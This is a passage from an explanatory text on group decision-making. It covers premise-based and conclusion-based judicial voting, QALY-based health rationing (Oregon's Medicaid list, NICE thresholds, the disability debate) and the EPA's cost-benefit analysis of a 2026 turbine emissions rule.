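Premise-based voting also gives judges a reason to misreport their views. In the contract case, the supplier loses under premise-based voting. Judge Baker, who thinks the supplier should win, can prevent this by voting that there was no breach, so that the breach claim fails by two votes to one. *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* proves that premise-based voting is safe from such manipulation only if people care about the group's reasons. If they care only about the verdict, premise-based and conclusion-based voting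 give the same results in equilibrium, when nobody can gain by changing their own votes. In the contract case, Baker and Clark can both vote no on both premises, and the supplier wins just as it would under conclusion-based voting.

Conclusion-based voting is less open to manipulation. Baker and Clark already get the verdict they want by voting honestly, and Adams cannot change it. But the court has no collective view on whether the contract was valid or whether the supplier broke it.

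The choice between the two procedures depends partly on what people are voting about. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, imagine three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, and they disagree about which restaurant has better food. Jane thinks the rib restaurant does, but wants the bistro because it is closer. If the friends voted on reasons, they would agree by two to one to go by the quality of the food, and by two to one that the rib restaurant has better food. Those votes would send them to the rib restaurant, but two of them want the bistro, and it would be strange to overrule them. A group trying to satisfy its members' preferences has little need to examine their reasons.

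Judges are supposed to get the law right, so their reasons matter more. Pettit goes further, arguing that any group needs publicly agreed reasons before it can justify imposing a decision on its members. Kornhauser and Sager think neither procedure is always better. Their 1993 article proposed that judges who face the paradox should discuss the stakes and then hold a "metavote" on which procedure to use. But the judges can work out which verdict each procedure will give, so Baker and Clark will choose the conclusion-based procedure if they care only about the verdict.

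Distance-based rules decide the reasons and the verdict together by picking the consistent set of answers that disagrees least with the judges' answers overall. In the contract case, Adams's answers differ from Baker's on two questions and from Clark's on two, for a total distance of four. Baker's and Clark's answers also have totals of four, while answering no to every question has a total of five. The three judges' sets of answers therefore tie, and the court needs some way to break the tie.

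Larger courts can get a clearer answer. If three judges on a court of seven agreed with Adams, two with Baker and two with Clark, Adams's answers would have a distance of eight and the other two sets ten each, so the supplier would lose. But the result depends on how the court divides the questions, since splitting "valid contract" into "offer" and "acceptance" would give that part of the case more weight. Judges can also manipulate the result. On the original court, if Baker pretends to think there was no breach, Clark's answers become the closest, with a distance of three, and the supplier wins.

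List and Pettit also consider requiring more than a simple majority. With three connected questions, any threshold above two thirds prevents contradictions. This requires seven votes on a court of nine and all three on a court of three. But many questions would then go unanswered, and a court has to decide the case in front of it.

List showed that majority voting on every question gives consistent answers if an odd number of judges can be lined up so that, on each question, everyone who says yes stands to one side of everyone who says no. The court then adopts the middle judge's answers, much as the median voter's favourite wins when preferences are single-peaked. Adams, Baker and Clark cannot be lined up this way because each of them is alone on one question, so all three would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

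### A majority without a shared reason

In the contract case, the two judges who find for the supplier have different reasons. Baker thinks there was no contract and Clark thinks there was no breach, but the court records only "not liable", as it would if they agreed completely.

In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made a former coal company pay for retired miners' health care. Four justices thought the law took the company's property unconstitutionally, and one thought it denied the company due process. The other four found no violation. By Cohen's count, the Court rejected the first ground five to four and the second eight to one, yet it struck down the law five to four. Four of the eight gave their view of due process only in passing. Earlier scholars had found roughly twenty voting paradoxes in the Court's history, and Cohen lists eleven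 involving precedent that they had overlooked or misclassified.

The missing reasons matter for later cases. Suppose Adams, Baker and Clark rule for the supplier and then hear two more disputes. In one, the contract is of the same kind as the original, and everyone agrees that the supplier broke it. Adams and Clark consider the contract valid, so the supplier loses. In the other, everyone agrees that the contract is valid, and the supplier did what it did in the original case. Adams and Baker consider this a breach, so the supplier loses. A lawyer who knew only the original verdict would have expected the supplier to win at least one of these cases.

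A court can treat like cases alike even when no majority of its judges agrees on the reasons. In 1986 Kornhauser and Sager imagined a court of three judges with different theories of free speech. The court upholds a ban on misleading advertisements but strikes down a ban on leaflets in public places and a ban on corporate campaigning in referendums. A different pair of judges forms the majority each time. If the same laws come back, the judges will vote as before, so the results will be the same. Lawyers can also predict how the court will treat a new kind of law, but only if they know each judge's theory, which the verdicts alone do not reveal.

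Courts that publish each judge's opinion preserve the judges' reasons even when the verdict omits them. A promotions committee that holds a secret yes-or-no ballot never collects its members' reasons, so an unsuccessful candidate cannot find out whether most members doubted her qualifications, her experience or her ability to get on with colleagues, or whether no single doubt was shared by a majority.

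## Quality-adjusted life years: Oregon's treatment list and the dispute over disability

Health economists try to measure how much good a treatment does, which a vote between funding a cancer drug and funding more hip replacements would not show. Their unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and being dead counts as zero. A year in worse health counts as a fraction, so four years at a weight of 0.5 come to two QALYs. A state that people consider worse than death can have a weight below zero.

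Suppose patients on the existing treatment live four years at 0.5, or two QALYs, and a new drug would give them five years at 0.6, or three. If the drug costs £32,000 more per patient, it costs £32,000 per QALY gained. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compares such figures with a threshold when it decides which medicines the National Health Service should fund. The standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY until April 2026, when NICE (2026) raised it to £25,000 to £35,000. The drug in this example would have been above the old range but is within the new one. A health minister, Baroness Merron (2026), told Parliament in the written answer *Prescription Drugs* that Britain had agreed to the increase in a trade deal with the United States. NICE already recommends 91 percent of the medicines it evaluates, and it expects to approve three to five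 more medicines or uses a year under the new range.

One QALY can represent different kinds of benefit. A drug that raised quality of life by 0.2 for five years without lengthening life would gain one QALY per patient. A drug that gave a hundred people 0.01 QALYs each would also gain one in total. Many analysts discount future years, so later benefits count for less. In lecture notes on cost-effectiveness, Baker (1999) calculates that at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, 59 extra years for a 21-year-old count as 18.9.

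### Where the weights come from

Patients describe their health by filling in a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, patients choose one of five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems, giving 3,125 possible combinations. Members of the public then supply the weights.

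The usual method is the time trade-off. An interviewer describes a state of health, such as moderate pain and slight difficulty walking, and offers a choice between ten years in that state and a shorter time in full health. The interviewer varies the shorter time until the person finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven years, the weight is 0.7. The method resembles the lottery questions that measure distances between options, with time in place of probability. It has a similar weakness, because the answer depends on how much the person values later years as well as on how bad she thinks the health state is. Someone who cares little about years eight to ten will give them up readily, which lowers the weight even if she doesn't think the health state is especially bad.

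For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026), interviewers questioned a representative sample of British adults on 102 health states, and a statistical model supplied weights for the others. The sample had about 1,200 people (Walker, 2026, *New EQ-5D-5L value set for the UK*). Two people may rate the same state at 0.9 and 0.3, but the published weight is a single figure for everyone. The method also settles interpersonal comparison by convention, counting a year in full health as 1 for each person, however much she enjoys it.

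Britain's previous weights came from interviews in the early 1990s that used a three-level version of the questionnaire. Researchers published a set of weights for England in 2018, but NICE declined to use them after independent experts raised concerns about the quality of the data. On 27 August 2026, NICE confirmed that it would adopt the new weights. They are generally higher and closer together than the previous ones, and anxiety, depression and trouble with usual activities have more influence.

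Giving poor health a higher weight raises the measured benefit of some treatments and lowers that of others. Suppose the weight of a state rises from 0.4 to 0.5. A drug that adds two years of life in that state now gains 1 QALY instead of 0.8. A drug that restores patients from that state to full health for two years now gains 1 instead of 1.2. Neither the patients' health nor the drugs' effects have changed. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, Lamb (2026) expects that in real appraisals life-extending treatments will tend to look better value and treatments that only improve quality of life will tend to look worse. Lamb, who writes for the British drug industry's trade body, warns that patients could lose access to some medicines.

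### Oregon ranks its treatments

In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Medicaid then refused a bone-marrow transplant to Coby Howard, a boy with leukaemia, which caused a public outcry. Legislators wanted a more defensible way to limit spending. They decided to insure more people but pay for fewer services, and in 1989 they set up a Health Services Commission to rank services from most to least important. Oregon would pay for services in that order until the money ran out.

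The commission ranked pairs of a condition and a treatment, such as appendicitis and surgery, by cost per QALY. Doctors estimated the chance of each outcome with and without treatment, and a survey of 1,001 Oregonians provided the weight for each outcome. The commission multiplied each outcome's probability by its weight and added the products to get the expected quality of life with and without treatment. It then multiplied the difference by the number of years the benefit would last and divided the cost by the result. An appendectomy came to $122 per QALY.

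The first list, in 1990, had about 1,600 pairs, and hardly anyone liked it. The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991) reported that treatments for thumb-sucking and acute headaches ranked far above treatment for cystic fibrosis. The physician David Hadorn gave the best-known example in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1991: capping a tooth ranked just above surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the woman if untreated.

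| | Gain in weight | Years of benefit | QALYs gained | Cost | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth cap | 0.08 | 4 | 0.32 | $38 | About $120 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | 34 | $4,015 | About $120 |

The operation does about a hundred times as much good as the cap and costs about a hundred times as much. Dividing cost by benefit hides how large each is. In effect, the list treated saving one woman's life as roughly equal to capping 105 teeth.

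The order of two treatments, such as the tooth cap and the operation, affects patients only if Oregon pays for one and not the other. But nobody could know in advance how far down the list a future legislature would fund treatments.

### The rule of rescue

Hadorn thought the list had failed because cost-effectiveness conflicts with the "rule of rescue", the bioethicist Albert Jonsen's term for the strong duty people feel to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger, even when the money could do more good elsewhere. The outcry in Oregon over Coby Howard fits this description. Hadorn concluded that no public plan could work if it ignored this duty.

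Another physician, David Eddy, replied in the same journal that Oregon had carried out the analysis badly. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter to the editor, summarizes the problems he found: the cost data contained errors, the quality-of-life scale defined health states too vaguely, the formula left out things people value, and Oregon had misapplied the method. The omitted values included the rule of rescue and the satisfaction of knowing that others will get help. So Eddy partly agreed with Hadorn, but he thought a better analysis could include what this one had missed. He also defended surprising results in principle. Baker reports him as saying that people wouldn't need the analysis if they already knew the right order, and that some critics had compared the benefits of two treatments but forgotten the costs.

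Later evidence supports Eddy's view of the data. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared Oregon's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two put treatments in the same order, and 0 that they were unrelated. For the 1990 list, which was supposed to rank treatments by cost-effectiveness, the correlation was −0.08, or almost no relation. It rose to 0.39 for the 1991 list, though by then the commission had stopped using the formula.

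Better data could have moved the tooth cap and the operation further apart in the ranking, but it would not have removed the feature Hadorn disliked. When a score divides cost by benefit, any small benefit can outrank any large one if it is cheap enough. A defender of the score can say this is correct because a hundred people in pain also matter. Someone who puts rescue first can reply that no number of capped teeth justifies letting a person die. More accurate dental costs would not settle this disagreement, because it is about whether trade-offs have a limit.

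The rule of rescue is hard to defend as fairness if it favours transplant patients only because we can identify them. A vaccination programme may save as many lives as a transplant programme for less money, but nobody will ever know whose. Someone who thinks that preventing death should always come before minor comfort can give the vaccine the same priority as the transplant.

### The revised list

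The commission dropped the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories. Treatments that prevent death from an acute illness and lead to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care and then treatments that prevent death without full recovery. Those that bring little or no improvement came last. Within each category, the commission ranked treatments by effectiveness and cost, and then members moved some by hand. Ranking by category can protect a limit, just as a vegetarian can rank every meatless dish above every meat dish. Dental caps cannot rank above a life-saving operation in a higher category, however cheap they become.

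Oregon needed federal permission for its plan, and in 1992 the administration of George H. W. Bush refused it under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Government lawyers argued that the commission might have absorbed prejudices against disabled people by surveying the public about quality of life. The health secretary said that Oregon would have faced lawsuits if he had approved the plan. The categories use no QALYs, but they raise a similar worry because saving someone who will recover fully ranks two places above saving someone who will be left with a disability.

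The commission had to remove the survey results. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan for the state, write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that federal lawyers would accept only two objective factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. They say the commissioners then relied more on their own judgment, which brought back many of the public's values. An observer could check and dispute the survey's weights much more easily than a commissioner's sense that one treatment belongs above another.

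After the plan went ahead, Oregon covered more services than before, excluded few and saved about 2 percent, according to research described in The Incidental Economist's *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb*. Many of the most expensive services were near the top of the list. DiPrete and Coffman consider expanded coverage the plan's main success, with more than 1.5 million people insured by 2007.

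In 2006 Oregon's commission went back to using a formula, though a different one. It gave each of nine new categories a weight, from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for inconsequential care. It combined this weight with scores for suffering, effects on other people, patients' vulnerability and several other factors, and used cost only to break ties. The commission therefore accepted a single score, though it had earlier rejected one that let low cost make up for low importance.

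### Ten years at 0.9 or 0.5

The federal government objected to the source of the weights in Oregon's survey. A more basic objection is that any weight below 1 makes some people's survival count for less.

Suppose a £200,000 drug would give ten more years of life to either of two people. The QALY calculation weights each of those years at 0.9 for Priya and at 0.5 for Sam, who permanently uses a wheelchair. Treating Priya gains nine QALYs at about £22,000 each, and treating Sam gains five at £40,000. With a threshold of £35,000 per QALY, the drug is good value for Priya and poor value for Sam. Health services usually apply QALYs to treatments, not individual patients, but the same arithmetic applies to a drug that prolongs life with a disabling illness.

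Sam might say that 0.5 is wrong. DREDF, a disability rights organization, points out in *Pharmaceutical Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) that disabled people typically rate their own quality of life far higher than other people imagine it to be. Undark's *Is the Medication You're Taking Worth Its Price?* gives an even lower figure, 0.35, as a possible weight for paralysis. If wheelchair users set the weight at 0.8, Sam's ten years would count as eight QALYs.

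But this correction also has a drawback for disabled people. A treatment that brought Sam up to 0.9 would gain 0.4 QALYs a year from a starting rating of 0.5, but only 0.1 from 0.8. The higher we rate life with a disability, the less a health service will pay to relieve the disability. Sen's doubt about measuring satisfaction also applies here. A person may be content because life with a disability is good, or because she has learned to expect little, and we can't tell which from her answer to a questionnaire.

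In 1987 the philosopher John Harris called the problem "double jeopardy". He argued that a disabled person already has one misfortune, and that ranking patients by QALYs adds a second, because her disability lowers her priority for life-saving treatment. Peter Singer, John McKie and colleagues replied in 1995 that the disability enters the calculation only once, when the size of the benefit is measured. They argued that people who didn't know whether they would be healthy or disabled would choose the rule that saves more healthy years, because each would rather survive in good health than in poor health. Harris answered that people want to go on living whatever their quality of life, and that each person's interest in doing so deserves equal weight.

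The two sides disagree about what a time trade-off can prove. A woman who would give up three of her ten years to be free of pain has compared two lives she might lead, without saying that someone in pain has a weaker claim to be saved than someone without it. Using her answer to choose between patients requires the further moral premise that a health service should produce as much health as possible regardless of who gets it. Singer and colleagues argued for that premise, and Harris rejected it.

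Replacing the QALY with equal treatment is difficult. *Bubbles under the Wallpaper* argues that favouring the healthy is one of four unpalatable consequences that every approach to setting priorities must face. Suppose that saving Priya, who has no disability, is as good as saving Sam, who has one. Suppose also that doctors could both save Sam and cure his disability, and that this would be exactly as good as saving Priya, since either patient would end up in good health. Saving Sam without the cure would then be as good as saving him with it, so the cure would be worth nothing.

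Anyone who finds that absurd has to give up something else. They can rank saving Priya above saving Sam without a cure, as the QALY does. They can say that saving and curing Sam is better than saving Priya, even though the two would be equally healthy. They can also deny that "equally good" is transitive, or say that the two rescues cannot be ranked at all. Diamond's objection to Harsanyi supports tossing a coin, which would give Priya and Sam equal chances, but a health service setting a price for a drug has no obvious equivalent. The political theorist Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that adjusting the weights for disability or age does not remove the apparent conflict between cost-effectiveness and non-discrimination. But he also argues that there is no sense of "discrimination" in which it is both unjust and an inevitable part of cost-effective rationing.

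### The argument in Washington

The National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, asked Congress to ban the use of QALYs in Medicaid and in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Its report *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019) bases the case on interviews, bioethicists' arguments and refusals of treatment in countries that use QALYs more heavily. The council acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether QALYs discriminate. It preferred methods that score several benefits separately and then weight each one, but conceded that no single alternative does everything the QALY does and that many can also discriminate.

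The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US organization that assesses whether drug prices are fair, answered the same day. ICER agreed that nobody should use cost-effectiveness to discriminate against disabled people, but argued that discarding quality-of-life measures means ignoring what patients say about their own lives. It also accused the council of treating whatever price a drug company sets as fair. ICER said that high prices keep patients from getting treatment, and that disabled people often need more treatment than others.

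Much of this disagreement is about what happens after an analyst declares a drug too expensive. If the company cuts its price, patients get the drug and the health service saves money, but if it refuses, patients go without. The same low score can therefore help or harm disabled people, depending on how the price negotiation ends.

American law already restricts QALYs. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare from using them, or similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability, as a threshold for coverage or payment. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 let Medicare negotiate some drug prices. Under a restriction on that power, quoted in a letter signed by the kidney patients' association AAKP, the government may not use research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less than extending the life of someone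 younger, not disabled or not terminally ill.

The 2022 wording mentions extending life but not improving it, so it doesn't rule out measures that treat added years equally but use quality weights to value relief from symptoms. Some advocates want these measures barred too. When the health department proposed a disability rule in 2023, the advocacy group Partnership to Improve Patient Care (2023) argued that the 2010 law doesn't distinguish between extending life and improving it, and asked that the final rule follow that law.

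A wider ban was still a proposal in March 2026, when the Partnership to Improve Patient Care reported that Representative Kat Cammack had reintroduced the Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act, which would prohibit QALYs and similar measures across federal programmes. The group also opposed plans to tie some Medicare drug prices to those in 19 other countries, because 18 of them use QALYs in decisions about value and pricing. Under those plans, Medicare could pay prices that depend partly on QALYs without calculating any itself.

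### Duchenne and eleven published analyses

Two recent studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether QALYs disadvantage disabled people. In *Discriminatory Properties of the Quality-Adjusted Life Year Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2024), Klimchak, Sedita and colleagues imagined a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that gradually destroys the muscles and shortens life. The treatment would delay decline and death by the same amount in five-year-olds who can still walk and 13-year-olds who no longer can. At $150,000 per QALY, the treatment's highest cost-effective price was 98 percent lower for the older group. At $100,000 or less, the treatment would not have been cost-effective for them even if it were free.

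A follow-up by Sedita, Klimchak and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, shows how this can happen. The model gives a weight of 0.73 to the early stage of the disease and 0.64 to the later stage in which patients can still walk. The weight falls to 0.21 when they lose the ability to walk and to 0.18 in the last stage, although patients who have just stopped walking can generally eat, write and use a computer, and most go to school. Sedita and colleagues compared three imaginary treatments, each with a ten-year delay. The results for 13-year-olds who can no longer walk, at $100,000 per QALY, were:

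| What the treatment delays | QALYs gained | Change in medical costs | Highest cost-effective price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline and death | 1.32 | +$193,301 | −$3,719 |
| Decline only | 0.13 | −$47,347 | $5,748 |
| Death only | 1.10 | +$274,407 | −$9,928 |

The treatment that delays both decline and death gains ten times as many QALYs as the one that delays only decline, but its value is negative because of the cost of care. After discounting, delaying death alone adds about six years of life at a weight of 0.18, so each year is worth $18,000 at this threshold. Each year also adds about $45,000 in medical costs, so the model counts it as a loss of $27,000, excluding the price of the drug.

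The low weight only partly explains why the treatment fails. At a threshold of $50,000 per QALY, even a year at the average American's weight of about 0.85 would be worth less than $45,000, and the treatment would still fail. The result also depends on the decision to count the cost of keeping patients alive against the treatment. When Sedita and colleagues left out those costs for the treatment that delays only death, its value became positive.

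The follow-up's five authors all work for or have advised Sarepta Therapeutics, which makes drugs for Duchenne and would benefit from higher valuations. This is a reason to check the inputs, but the model came from an earlier ICER assessment, and anyone can redo the arithmetic. The limits of the design matter more, because no real drug does what the imaginary ones do, and the study covers only one disease, in which the weight drops unusually sharply at one stage. The study shows that the QALY can produce such a result, but not how often it does.

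In *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?*, Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026) constructed five theoretical scenarios in which treatments affect quality of life or survival differently, and found no systematic bias. Whether the disabled or the non-disabled group gained more depended on how much the treatment changed quality and length of life in each group. They then searched a registry of published analyses for studies of chronic illnesses, including rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. In 9 of the 11 analyses they found, the disabled subgroup gained more QALYs, had a lower cost per QALY or did better at a lower cost. In *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026), the health economics society ISPOR said the study showed no evidence that QALYs inherently disadvantage disabled people.

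The word "inherently" is important. If the claim is that disabled patients always lose, a single counterexample refutes it, and Ma and colleagues have nine. But 9 out of 11 is not an estimate of how often disabled patients do well across medicine, because the analyses come from a few selected diseases. Nor do the nine cases answer the complaint about added years. Both studies can be right, as Priya and Sam show:

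| | Priya | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment that improves ten years of life | From 0.9 to 0.95: 0.5 QALYs | From 0.5 to 0.7: 2 QALYs |
| Treatment that adds ten years of life | At 0.9: 9 QALYs | At 0.5: 5 QALYs |

Sam gains more from the first treatment because he has more room to improve, and less from the second because his extra years count for less. A study of treatments that mostly improve quality of life will therefore tend to find that QALYs favour people like Sam, while a study of treatments that prolong life with an irreversible disability will tend to find the opposite. To learn which effect is more common, someone would have to sample analyses from all of medicine and separate gains in quality from gains in survival.

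### Counting added years equally

The equal value of life years gained, which ICER reports alongside the QALY, changes only the second row of that table. It gives every added year the same weight for all patients. In the Duchenne study that weight was 0.851, the average for the general American population, so ten added years would count as about 8.5 for both Priya and Sam. Improvements in quality during years the patient would have lived anyway count as before. With this measure and a threshold of $100,000, the treatment that delays both decline and death becomes the most valuable of the three for boys who can no longer walk, at up to $20,526 a year.

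Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024) note in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* that the 2022 law has revived interest in such measures. But this one discards information that patients care about. Two drugs might each add ten years to the same patient's life, one leaving her in constant pain, at a weight of 0.3, and the other leaving her comfortable, at 0.8. The measure gives both drugs 8.5, though she would easily choose the second.

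The total can also depend on whether the benefits come together or in stages. Suppose one drug gives Sam ten extra years at a quality of 0.5 and, once doctors have adopted it, a second drug raises the quality of those years to 0.85. The first drug scores 8.5, or 0.85 for each added year. The second scores another 3.5 for improving years that Sam would now have lived without it, which brings the total to 12. A single drug that gave Sam the same ten years at 0.85 would score only 8.5.

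The Partnership to Improve Patient Care objects to this measure too and says federal law forbids it. Comparing the QALY with the equal-value measure, the Partnership says that every measure favours some conditions over others, and it opposes relying on any single one.

### Giving more weight to severe illness

NICE keeps the ordinary QALY but multiplies it when an illness is severe. It compares the QALYs that patients can expect on existing treatment with those of other people of the same age and sex. When NICE introduced this severity modifier in 2022, it gave a weight of 1.2 to QALYs gained by patients who stood to lose at least 12 QALYs, or 85 percent of the normal total. The weight rose to 1.7 for those who stood to lose at least 18, or 95 percent. At the higher weight, ten added years at a quality of 0.5 count as 8.5 QALYs instead of five. NICE also makes exceptions for some kinds of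 treatment, such as those for very rare diseases, where its threshold is £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

The modifier is a compromise between maximizing total health and giving priority to the worst off, the two rules that would have led the town council to build different projects. It means the health service produces less health in total. With a threshold of £35,000, a weight of 1.7 allows NICE to pay £59,500 for one QALY in a severe illness, although the same money could have bought 1.7 QALYs for patients who are less ill. The cut-offs are also abrupt: a loss of 11.9 QALYs may add no extra weight, while a loss of 12 adds 20 percent.

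Someone also has to decide which patients are worst off. NICE's earlier scheme gave extra weight to drugs that prolong life for people close to death. These drugs have had less priority under the severity modifier, according to OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, though the new weights may help them by favouring longer life. The new weights can also work against these drugs. If a year of illness counts for more than before, patients on existing treatment appear to lose fewer QALYs, and their illness can drop below a severity cut-off without any improvement in their health.

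## Cost-benefit analysis: the US air-pollution rule of January 2026

A cost per QALY keeps health and money in separate units, so someone still has to decide how much a QALY is worth. Cost-benefit analysis puts a dollar value on health. An analyst can then subtract a policy's costs from its benefits and report one net figure. Since 1981, presidents of both parties have required US agencies to prepare these analyses for major regulations.

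In November 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed stricter limits on nitrogen oxides from new combustion turbines, which generate electricity and drive gas pipelines. Nitrogen oxides help to form ozone and fine particles, and both can cause early deaths. The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) shows how the agency reached its net figure:

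1. It estimated the change in emissions. In 2030, for example, turbines would emit 1,744 fewer tons of nitrogen oxides.
2. It used studies of pollution and health to estimate how many deaths and illnesses each ton causes.
3. It put a dollar value on those deaths and illnesses. For fine particles this came to about $20,000 a ton on the lower of two estimates, or $34 million in 2030.
4. It did the same for ozone and for every other year up to 2032, discounted later years at 2 percent a year, and added up the results.
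5. It subtracted the cost of the pollution controls and the harm from their side effects.

### The price of a small risk

Most of the $20,000 comes from avoiding early deaths, which made up 98 percent of the benefits that EPA priced for fine particles and 95 percent of those for ozone. Economists value avoided deaths by looking at what people will pay to reduce small risks. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The $10 million is called the value of a statistical life. It equals each person's payment divided by the reduction in their risk.

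EPA used $12.8 million, the average from 26 studies published between 1974 and 1991. Some were surveys of what people would pay for safety, and others looked at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work.

This figure applies only to small risks spread over many people. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, stress that it is not the value of a human life. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a tiny risk probably doesn't have $10 million to save herself from certain death, and she would not agree to die in exchange for $10 million.

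The figure is also an average. Half of the 100,000 people might pay $190 each and the other half $10 each, perhaps because the second group are poorer and not because they care less about dying. EPA uses the same figure for everyone, so a poor person's death counts as much as a rich person's.

### Winners who could compensate losers

A positive net figure means that the people who gain from a policy could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed this test in 1939. It doesn't require anyone to pay the compensation. Consider two policies that affect two towns, Hillside, where households earn $160,000 a year, and Riverside, where they earn $40,000:

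| | Hillside | Riverside | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | Gains $30 million | Loses $20 million | $10 million |
| Policy B | Loses $20 million | Gains $30 million | $10 million |

Both policies pass the test with the same score. If Hillside paid Riverside $20 million under policy A, nobody would be worse off. Sen objected that the test is unnecessary if the winners compensate the losers, and unconvincing if they don't. The test's defenders reply that a government adopts many policies, so most people will win more often than they lose, and that taxes and benefits can help those who don't. This reply is weaker if the same town keeps losing.

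EPA's analysis of the proposed turbine rule included a chapter that looked at who lived within five kilometres of 130 existing sites. Black people made up 14 percent of these residents and 12 percent of the national population. But nobody knew where the new turbines would go, and EPA warned that living near a turbine is not a measure of exposure to its pollution. The analysis of the final rule does not include a chapter of this kind.

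### Two analyses of two different rules

The 2024 proposal would have required many new turbines to use selective catalytic reduction, a process in which ammonia turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Some of the ammonia escapes and forms fine particles. The equipment also makes turbines slightly less efficient, so they emit more carbon dioxide.

The final rule, published on 15 January 2026, requires this level of control only for large turbines that run heavily. It also loosens the existing limit for large, highly efficient turbines that run less. The EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) puts a dollar value on the fuel these efficient turbines would save, but not on the rule's health effects.

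| Totals for 2025–2032 unless stated | 2024 proposal | 2026 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides in 2032 | 2,659 tons less | 15 to 296 tons less |
| Ammonia in 2032 | 232 tons more | 54 tons more |
| Cost of stricter limits | $166 million | $19.4 million |
| Savings from the looser limit | None | $53.2 million to $106.4 million |
| Benefits of less nitrogen oxide | $195 million and $674 million | Not priced |
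| Harm from side effects | $88.4 million and $169 million | Not priced |
| Net result | Loss of $58.7 million and gain of $340 million | Saving of $33.8 million to $87.0 million, excluding health |

The last row does not show whether the final rule is better or worse than the proposal, because the rules differ and EPA calculated their figures differently. EPA expected the proposal to raise costs for about 22 turbines a year and the final rule to raise them for only three. The proposal's figures are in 2023 dollars with a 2 percent discount rate, and the final rule's are in 2024 dollars with a 3 percent rate. At a 7 percent rate, which EPA also reported, the final rule's savings fall to between $6 million and $27.5 million.

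EPA also used different periods for different items. It counted fuel savings over each efficient turbine's 30-year life, but its emissions table and the running costs of the stricter controls stop in 2032.

EPA calculated two net results for the proposal because it used two sets of health studies. It presented the results as separate estimates, not as the ends of a range. About two thirds of the difference in benefits comes from the ozone benefits, which were $43 million when EPA counted deaths from short-term exposure and $360 million when it counted deaths from long-term exposure. Whether the proposal would do more good than harm therefore depended largely on the scientific question of how to count deaths from ozone.

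### EPA's reasons and the reply

EPA said that its past practice had given the public "a false sense of precision". It would stop putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it was confident enough in its methods, though it would still report changes in emissions.

One of its complaints was about using an average value per ton, since the harm from a ton of pollution depends on the weather, the chemistry of the air and how many people live nearby. For the turbine proposal, EPA had no values for turbines, so it borrowed those for industrial boilers. A 2019 evaluation compared the per-ton method with full air-quality modelling in five scenarios. The per-ton estimates of total fine-particle benefits were within 30 percent of the full model's in four scenarios and within 60 percent in the fifth, but such methods did worse for nitrogen oxides. These errors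 matter, but they are smaller than the more than threefold gap between the two benefit estimates EPA had published for the proposal.

EPA also objected to its own past practice of giving single figures. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the agency has published ranges, confidence intervals and alternative calculations for decades, and that its guidelines call for a best estimate alongside a range. Hubbell is defending his own work, since he led the team that developed EPA's software for estimating these benefits, but the 2024 analysis supports him on this point. He and Krupnick add that EPA did not apply the same standard to costs, which are also uncertain. The ranges in the final analysis reflect how many turbines companies might build, not uncertainty about what each will cost.

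A third question is whether cleaner air still helps where pollution is already below the national standard. EPA said the standards are widely understood to separate clean air from unacceptable pollution, and that effects at low concentrations are especially uncertain. Hubbell and Krupnick answer that the standard is a policy decision, and that studies have found no level below which fine particles are harmless. They accept that the evidence is weaker at low concentrations, but think EPA should therefore report more uncertainty rather than drop the estimate.

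Finally, EPA noted that even for rules aimed at other pollutants, most of the benefits given a dollar value came from reducing fine particles and ozone. In 2012, for instance, the agency estimated that a rule on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants would cost nearly $10 billion a year. It valued the reduction in toxic pollution at only $4 million to $6 million, but the accompanying reduction in particles at $37 billion to $90 billion. Hubbell and Krupnick argue that a benefit counts whether or not it was the aim. The 55-mile-an-hour speed limit that Congress set in 1974 to save fuel also prevented road deaths, and an analysis that ignored that benefit would have been wrong.

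### Would the missing figures have changed the rule?

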